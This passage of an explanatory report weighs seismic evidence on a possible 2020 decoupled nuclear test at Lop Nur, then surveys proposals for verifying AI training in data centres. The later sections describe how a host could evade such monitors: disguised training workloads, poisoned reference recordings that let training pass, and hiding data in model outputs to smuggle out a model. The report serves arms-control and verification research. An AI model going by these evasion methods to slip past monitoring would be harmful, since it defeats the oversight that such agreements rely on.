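If the event was an explosion, the estimate of its yield depends on how much of the energy went into the rock. A device packed tightly in hard rock transfers the most energy. For such a device, the formula used for Iran gives about 5 tonnes at magnitude 2.75, or about 25 if the local rock weakens signals by half a magnitude unit. *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (Ford, 2026) gives similar estimates of 3 to 15 tonnes from NORSAR and about 10 from Yeaw.

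Decoupling would raise these figures greatly. In a big enough cavity, most of the explosion's energy goes into compressing the gas inside, and the walls barely move. Liang cites the National Academies' 2012 review, which gives a maximum reduction factor of 70 in salt and 20 to 40 in other rock. These factors would raise a figure of 10 tonnes to 700 tonnes in salt and 200 to 400 tonnes in other rock.

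Analysts disagree about which decoupling factor suits Lop Nur. Rodgers and Bermudez write in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* that the site is built into a salt lake and is therefore suitable for decoupling. According to Liang, China conducted its known tests there in granite and other rock, so the lower factors seem more appropriate. A salt lake at the surface is also not the same as a thick body of salt deep underground.

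SWP argues that 200 to 400 tonnes would be too much for the chemical explosions used in permitted experiments, so the event was probably nuclear. This argument is circular, because the figure is that high only if one assumes that China muffled an explosion in a cavity. Without that assumption, the signal fits a chemical explosion of a few tonnes or an earthquake just as well.

A cavity of this kind is also hard to build. Kitov estimates that hiding a 1-kiloton explosion takes a cavity about 20 metres in radius, which means excavating some 33,500 cubic metres of rock. If the volume scales with the yield, a 300-tonne explosion would need about 10,000 cubic metres. Long, tunnel-like cavities are easier to dig, but in experiments with chemical explosives they reduced the signal only by a factor of five to ten. Gas from a nuclear explosion could also escape through cracks in hard rock and reveal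 the test even if no seismic station detected it.

### Would China's own stations have settled it?

It is not publicly known whether China's certified stations were transmitting on 22 June 2020, or what they recorded. In April 2020 the Secretariat's spokeswoman denied any break in transmission since September 2019, so the stations were probably still transmitting in June. The State Department's complaint about blocked data does not cover that day because, as Ford explains, officials drafted the report containing it before 22 June.

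Even if all five were working, the two seismic arrays among them may not have helped much. Lanzhou is about 1,450 kilometres from the test site and Hailar more than 2,500, both much farther than PS23 in Kazakhstan. China's four auxiliary stations are no better placed, so the seismic evidence might look much the same if China had sent no data that day.

China does have recordings that could help, because it runs its own earthquake stations in Xinjiang, the region around Lop Nur. A clear recording from 200 kilometres away could show where the events occurred and whether they resemble known earthquakes. China has no obligation to release such data, but it has a good reason to if the events were natural.

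### Squeezing more out of foreign stations

The 500-tonne figure describes what the network can reliably identify in routine work. Kitov finds that the IDC's bulletin for the region around Lop Nur is complete only down to about magnitude 4.0, equivalent to 250 tonnes to just over a kiloton of tightly packed explosive. Many smaller events leave traces in the data that the standard software does not link together.

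One way to find them is to use recordings of past events as templates. A computer slides each template along new data and looks for matching signals, including ones too weak to stand out from the noise. Kitov reports that this can lower the detection threshold by a factor of ten. He used 76 templates on the data for 21 to 23 June 2020 and found 30 candidate events, 12 of them on the 22nd. Two-thirds fell between 06:00 and 15:00, which suggests mining and other industrial work.

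Analysts had not yet checked the candidates by hand, and Kitov does not identify any of them with the signals at 09:18. The method works best for events close to the one that supplied the template. According to a 2020 report by two experts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, cited by Liang, templates from known test sites may reveal explosions of a few tonnes. Those templates would not provide the same sensitivity if a state tested somewhere new.

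NORSAR had tried another approach nearly 20 years earlier. *Site-Specific Threshold Monitoring (SSTM) applied to the Lop Nor test site* (2002) describes a method that used only stations outside China, each tuned to Lop Nur. To test it, seismologists scaled recordings of four past events down to magnitudes 3.0 and 3.5 and added the eight copies to the data for a day in September 2001. The software flagged six, and the other two were clearly visible.

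NORSAR put the network's detection threshold for the site at about magnitude 3.0, which corresponds to a tightly packed explosion of roughly 10 to 55 tonnes. The thresholds for individual arrays were higher, at 3.2 to 3.8. These results were preliminary, and analysts would have had to look at up to 15 peaks a day. The closest station in the test was about 1,000 kilometres away and the test did not include PS23, so the threshold should be somewhat lower now.

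The 2020 event was thus just below what foreign stations could reliably detect at a well-studied test site in 2001, and far below the Secretariat's worldwide figure.

### Satellites, secrets and inspectors

Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of Lop Nur's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. This is weak evidence against a test there, because workers could have dug a cavity before March, a muffled explosion might leave no mark on the surface, and the images covered only part of a large site. Images from other years show new tunnels and drilling, which are good reasons to watch the site, but the United States and Russia have also been building at their own test sites.

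National seismic stations can add to the network's data. SWP says some of them also recorded the event, which is hard to reconcile with NORSAR's finding of a single station unless governments have withheld those recordings. On 30 September 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

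Ford, a former US official who held DiNanno's post, finds the accusation highly credible. He reasons that seismic data could not have revealed preparations for larger tests, so officials must also have secret intelligence. He is probably right about that, but Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether such intelligence exists, and other governments cannot assess evidence they haven't seen. Ford also wants the United States to resume small tests, which the accusation would help to justify.

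If the treaty were in force, the United States could demand an explanation from China and then request an on-site inspection, which at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members would have to approve. Inspectors could look for fresh excavation, listen for aftershocks and sample gas from the soil. Radioactive xenon or argon-37 at the suspected location would be strong evidence of a recent nuclear explosion and could settle a case that seismology cannot.

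Inspectors would still need to know where to look. The Protocol lets an inspection area extend no more than 50 kilometres in any direction. The Secretariat's two published epicentres are 59 kilometres apart, so one inspection could not include both, let alone the test site. A better recording from nearby would therefore make an inspection more useful. Speed also matters, because the xenon would have decayed long before the United States made its accusation in 2026.

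States could arrange visits without waiting for the treaty to enter into force. The Biden administration invited observers from the other four recognized nuclear powers to the Nevada test site, but SWP reports that China and Russia declined. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest reciprocal visits to Nevada, Lop Nur and Novaya Zemlya.

### How far foreign stations can replace the host's

The table gives a rough answer for underground explosions. The lower magnitudes are for regions where the rock weakens the signal by half a magnitude unit.

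| Explosion | Magnitude | What foreign seismic stations can do | What a host station nearby would add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 tonnes or more, tightly packed | At least 3.7–4.2 | Detect and locate it, and usually tell it from an earthquake | A more precise location |
| 100 tonnes, tightly packed | 3.2–3.7 | Probably detect it at a well-studied test site, less reliably elsewhere | Better location and identification |
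| 10 tonnes tightly packed, or 400 tonnes muffled 40 times | 2.5–3.0 | Perhaps record it at one or two stations near the border | Possibly the only evidence good enough to identify it |

The last column assumes that the host has a station within a few hundred kilometres. That is true of much of Iran, because PS21 is near Tehran. China has no certified seismic station that close to Lop Nur, so the network would lose less there if China stopped sending data.

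Radionuclide stations are harder to replace, because which of them can detect a plume depends on the wind. The station at Lanzhou is about 1,450 kilometres east-southeast of Lop Nur, and the one at Ulaanbaatar in Mongolia is about 1,600 kilometres northeast, so a plume that passes over Lanzhou could miss Ulaanbaatar. By the time the plume reached Japan, it would be weaker and more mixed with xenon from reactors. Osugi noted in March 2026 that nobody had announced a radionuclide detection linked to the 2020 event. If Lanzhou's station was working that week, its spectra are in the IDC's archive, where any signatory can examine them.

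Foreign infrasound and hydroacoustic stations can replace the host's more easily when an explosion is in the atmosphere or at sea, because the sound carries far. Most of the hydroacoustic stations are also on remote islands, far from any country likely to be suspected of testing. Probably none of these stations would detect a small device exploded deep under a mountain.

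## Proposals for monitoring equipment in AI data centres

An explosion shakes the ground on both sides of a border, so foreign seismic stations can partly replace a host's own. The use of computers for artificial intelligence (AI) leaves far fewer traces abroad, and some researchers now want to help states monitor it. They mainly want to monitor training, a long computation that creates an AI model by repeatedly adjusting the billions of numbers inside it. Running a finished model to answer users is called inference. Both take place in data centres on specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs).

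An agreement might require the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines a jointly governed secretariat that would receive records of chip use and request access if something looked wrong.

The test ban is one of the precedents for monitoring AI data centres. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) counts the International Monitoring System among three nuclear verification systems with no known major failure. This finding can't rule out failures that nobody discovered. It is also consistent with the interruptions in China, Iran and Russia, because a station can send no data for years without a known test going undetected.

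### Devices on and beside the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways to check computing that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. The host would declare what its chips did. The inspecting side would have to establish that the declaration was true and complete, and that the host had no hidden data centres.

One option is to build the monitor into the chip. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could then sign a record of every job. This would give the clearest view of the computation, but the host's own companies might have designed the chip, and researchers have often broken such security features. Many hardware flaws cannot be fixed after manufacture. Replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, about 38 times the Commission's total budgets since 1997.

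Network taps would instead copy the data that pass between chips or servers. A single tap could fill a one-terabyte disk in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to keep only random samples. Baker and colleagues say that using such data to show that the chips ran only the declared program is an unsolved problem.

Power sensors are simpler. They can show how long the chips were active, and the inspecting side can then check whether the declared work explains all that time:

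chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization).

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. Suppose 10,000 chips run for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and each can do at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. The host declares 10²⁵ operations. If the inspecting side assumes 50 per cent utilization, the declared work accounts for about 5.6 million chip-hours and leaves 23 per cent of the time unexplained. But if the host's programmers achieved only 40 per cent, the work took 6.9 million chip-hours and almost none of the time is unexplained.

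These values are illustrative. Real utilization ranges from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, depending on the work and the hardware, so the method suits agreements that can tolerate some undeclared computing.

### Recognizing training from its electricity use

Sensors may also reveal what kind of work a chip is doing. The table compares four tests. The first is from *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026), and the second is from Rahman and Tajdari.

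| Device | Tested on | Ordinary training | Disguised training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current probe, with software that learned from labelled examples | Real GPU | 97% accuracy | 48–88% for one disguise; at least 98% with a second test |
| The chips' own activity counters | Nine types of GPU | 98% accuracy | As low as 43% |
| Current probe, with software that learned only permitted work | One GPU, 23.4 hours | At least 99.9% of five-second windows | At least 99.9% of five-second windows |
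| Power meter for a whole data centre | Simulation | At least 96% of five-minute windows | As low as 27% of windows, but at least 87% of runs within a day |

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports the third test and summarizes the first two. The test follows a strategy that Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The inspecting side records what permitted work looks like and investigates anything that looks different, so it doesn't have to guess how a host might disguise training. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training inserted between inference work, typically after three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

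At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 monitored chips would have about 27,000 false alarms a day, though one false alarm is a weak basis for an estimate. The test also used a model with only 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

A host could sabotage the monitor by running training while the inspecting side records the permitted work. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5 per cent of the windows in one set of these recordings would exceed it. If training makes up 5 per cent of that set, the threshold rises until some training passes as normal. Adding 90 seconds of training (18 windows) to 28 minutes of permitted work (340 windows) was enough to hide training that shared a chip with inference. The monitor raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so the inspecting side would not have noticed the sabotage.

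Kimpson suggests testing the monitor by running a known training workload and checking whether the monitor flags it, much as engineers at Mina deliberately caused faults before the station was certified. This test exposes some bad reference recordings, but it would not have exposed the 90 seconds of sabotage, because the monitor still flagged over 99 per cent of ordinary training.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes the data-centre meter in the last row. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, roughly once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Because the rhythm drifts, the paper tracks it with a method borrowed from sonar. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. An ordinary billing meter adds up consumption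 over many minutes, so it would not show the rhythm.

The most effective disguise was to vary greatly the amount of work in each cycle. In small training experiments, the operator then needed 93 to 267 per cent more computing to get the same result. These findings are promising, but the power data came from a model, not a real data centre. The meter also detects a repeating cycle rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle would set it off.

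### Who would look after the sensors

Baker and colleagues want both sides to agree on one simple, open design for the sensors, and perhaps to develop it jointly. The inspecting side could buy the sensors from suppliers it trusts. The host could scan them for hidden functions, take a random sample apart and watch the manufacturing. The inspecting side would make sure that the sensors were in place and in tamper-evident cases, and would routinely send inspectors to check a random sample. The host's staff would accompany the inspectors, as in nuclear inspections.

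The inspectors would read the sensors' logs on site, so the host would have no live transmission to block, unlike at a test ban station. But presumably a gap might go unnoticed until the next visit. Kimpson's three-second detection would be of little use unless a computer that both sides trusted analysed the readings immediately.

The main text of the proposal does not say who would repair the sensors. Local operators do most repairs at test ban stations, but a technician can't open a sealed data centre sensor without destroying the evidence that nobody has tampered with it, so the two sides would probably have to replace the whole device together. With one sensor per chip, a large programme might need a million of them. If each failed once in ten years, about 270 would fail every day, and a host could hide a deliberate disconnection among these failures. One sensor per server rack would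 mean fewer failures, but also less precise measurements.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the agreement could make disconnecting the sensors a violation in itself, with a presumption that a host that did so was hiding something worse. In ambiguous cases, the inspecting side could ask for an explanation, investigate, demand more intrusive checks or require the host to pause its chips.

A stronger option is a sealed server that stops working unless it keeps receiving permission. A host that cut off this kind of monitor would lose the use of its computers, while it loses little by switching off a seismic station. The inspecting side could misuse this control, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

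### A sealed gateway

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device on the links between a data centre and the outside world. It would compute a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of all the content passing through. The inspecting side would receive only the fingerprints, and the host would keep the original data.

Later, the inspecting side could pick some fingerprints and require the host to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would rerun the computations. If a share *p* of the host's records is false, *k* random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

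The gateway would also make it harder to smuggle out the results of secret work. It would release data on a fixed schedule and overwrite unused fields with random numbers. Both sides would generate these numbers together, and each would commit to its contribution before seeing the other's, so neither could choose the numbers.

The two sides would not need to trust the same processor. The inspecting side's processor would compute the fingerprints, and a unit under the host's control would send them out at regular intervals, so that the processor could not leak secrets through its timing. Optical splitters would give each side a copy of the signals so that it could check the other's work. The gateway could sit just behind the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic. Cankaya and colleagues assume that somebody also watches the building for other connections, but leave that problem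 to others.

Their main text does not assign responsibility for repairs either. Presumably each side would have to repair its own parts, since neither could trust the other's technicians. A data centre might then stay offline until foreign engineers arrived, unless it had a second gateway.

A host that disconnects the gateway should immediately lose outside access to its chips, because they are meant to have no other link. The fingerprints would also stop, so the inspecting side would know when the gap began. These are inferences from the design, and they fail if the host can secretly lay another cable.

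The gateway makes it harder to get the results of secret training out of the building, but it cannot prevent the training itself. It also has a serious weakness, because the outputs of AI models vary slightly for innocent technical reasons and a host could use this variation to hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token (a word or part of a word). In the worst case, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the outputs exactly reproducible would largely close this channel.

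The proposal had not been tested in hardware when it appeared. A software simulation handled 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. Similar filtering devices have already reached that speed, so the gap may be easy to close. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost roughly as much as a few months' work by a small engineering team.

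### What other countries can detect

AI training produces no signal comparable to the seismic waves that reached Kazakhstan from near Lop Nur. Satellites can help find data centres, partly from their heat, but Baker and colleagues regard them only as a supplement. A host could build a data centre underground or underwater, and its location reveals little about what it computes. Training produces a regular pattern in the power supply, but detecting it requires a suitable meter on the right cable.

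People may be a better source of information abroad. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues therefore propose protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. A government could still pick a small, loyal team for a secret project, and automating AI research may make such a team easier to assemble.

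Spare monitors are another partial answer. Baker and colleagues want several largely independent layers of verification, so that a network tap might detect activity that a power sensor missed. But two monitors in one building are less independent than two seismic stations in different countries, because one host controls access to both monitors. Separate ownership of the devices would help against tampering, but not against a government that denied access to the building.

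### Commercial and military secrets

A network tap could expose a company's most valuable model or its users' data, whereas a seismometer reveals little of commercial value. Daley argues that each additional measure of assurance may also reveal something an adversary could exploit, and that better AI analysis makes this worse by extracting more from the same data.

This is an old problem in arms control. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year for a comprehensive test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and Daley notes that neither came from seismology. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

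One way to protect the host's data is to send only fingerprints of it. Another is to examine the data in a secure computing facility that releases only a small amount of information, such as whether the host passed. Power sensors collect far less than network taps, but they still pose some risk. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research on spying on GPUs through their magnetic fields.

The drawback of all these protections is that other countries have to trust the inspecting side's verdict if only that side can run the tests. The test ban avoids this problem because the IDC shares its raw data with every member state. Baker and colleagues note that hosts might trust a neutral inspecting body more, but that it would take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major power.

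### Data centres multiply and move

The test ban's negotiators could list 321 stations and fix most of their positions, but a list of data centres would soon be out of date. Baker and colleagues instead propose that owners declare their large collections of chips, so that the duty to accept monitors could apply wherever the chips are.

One proposal for finding undeclared chips is to check the location and ownership of random samples, from the factory until the chips are destroyed. Sales records alone would not be enough. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025 despite American export controls, enough to fill 45 data centres with 10,000 chips each.

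If both governments joined an agreement, it might produce better records, because China would have promised to help keep them. But a two-country agreement would not be enough, since other countries could rent out their chips. Daley accepts that a real system would need the cooperation of other states that host chips and cloud services.

### What states could use now

Assessments of these tools' readiness differ partly because they consider different agreements. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative new technology, and some with existing hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more cautious about the devices, placing those most needed for treaties, including meters built into chips and hardware off-switches, at the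 research stage.

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often make up for missing technology. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, adds in the forum post *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. This is plausible because it is much easier to check that a building full of chips is switched off than to check which program it is running. Better monitors would let the parties switch the chips back on for permitted work.
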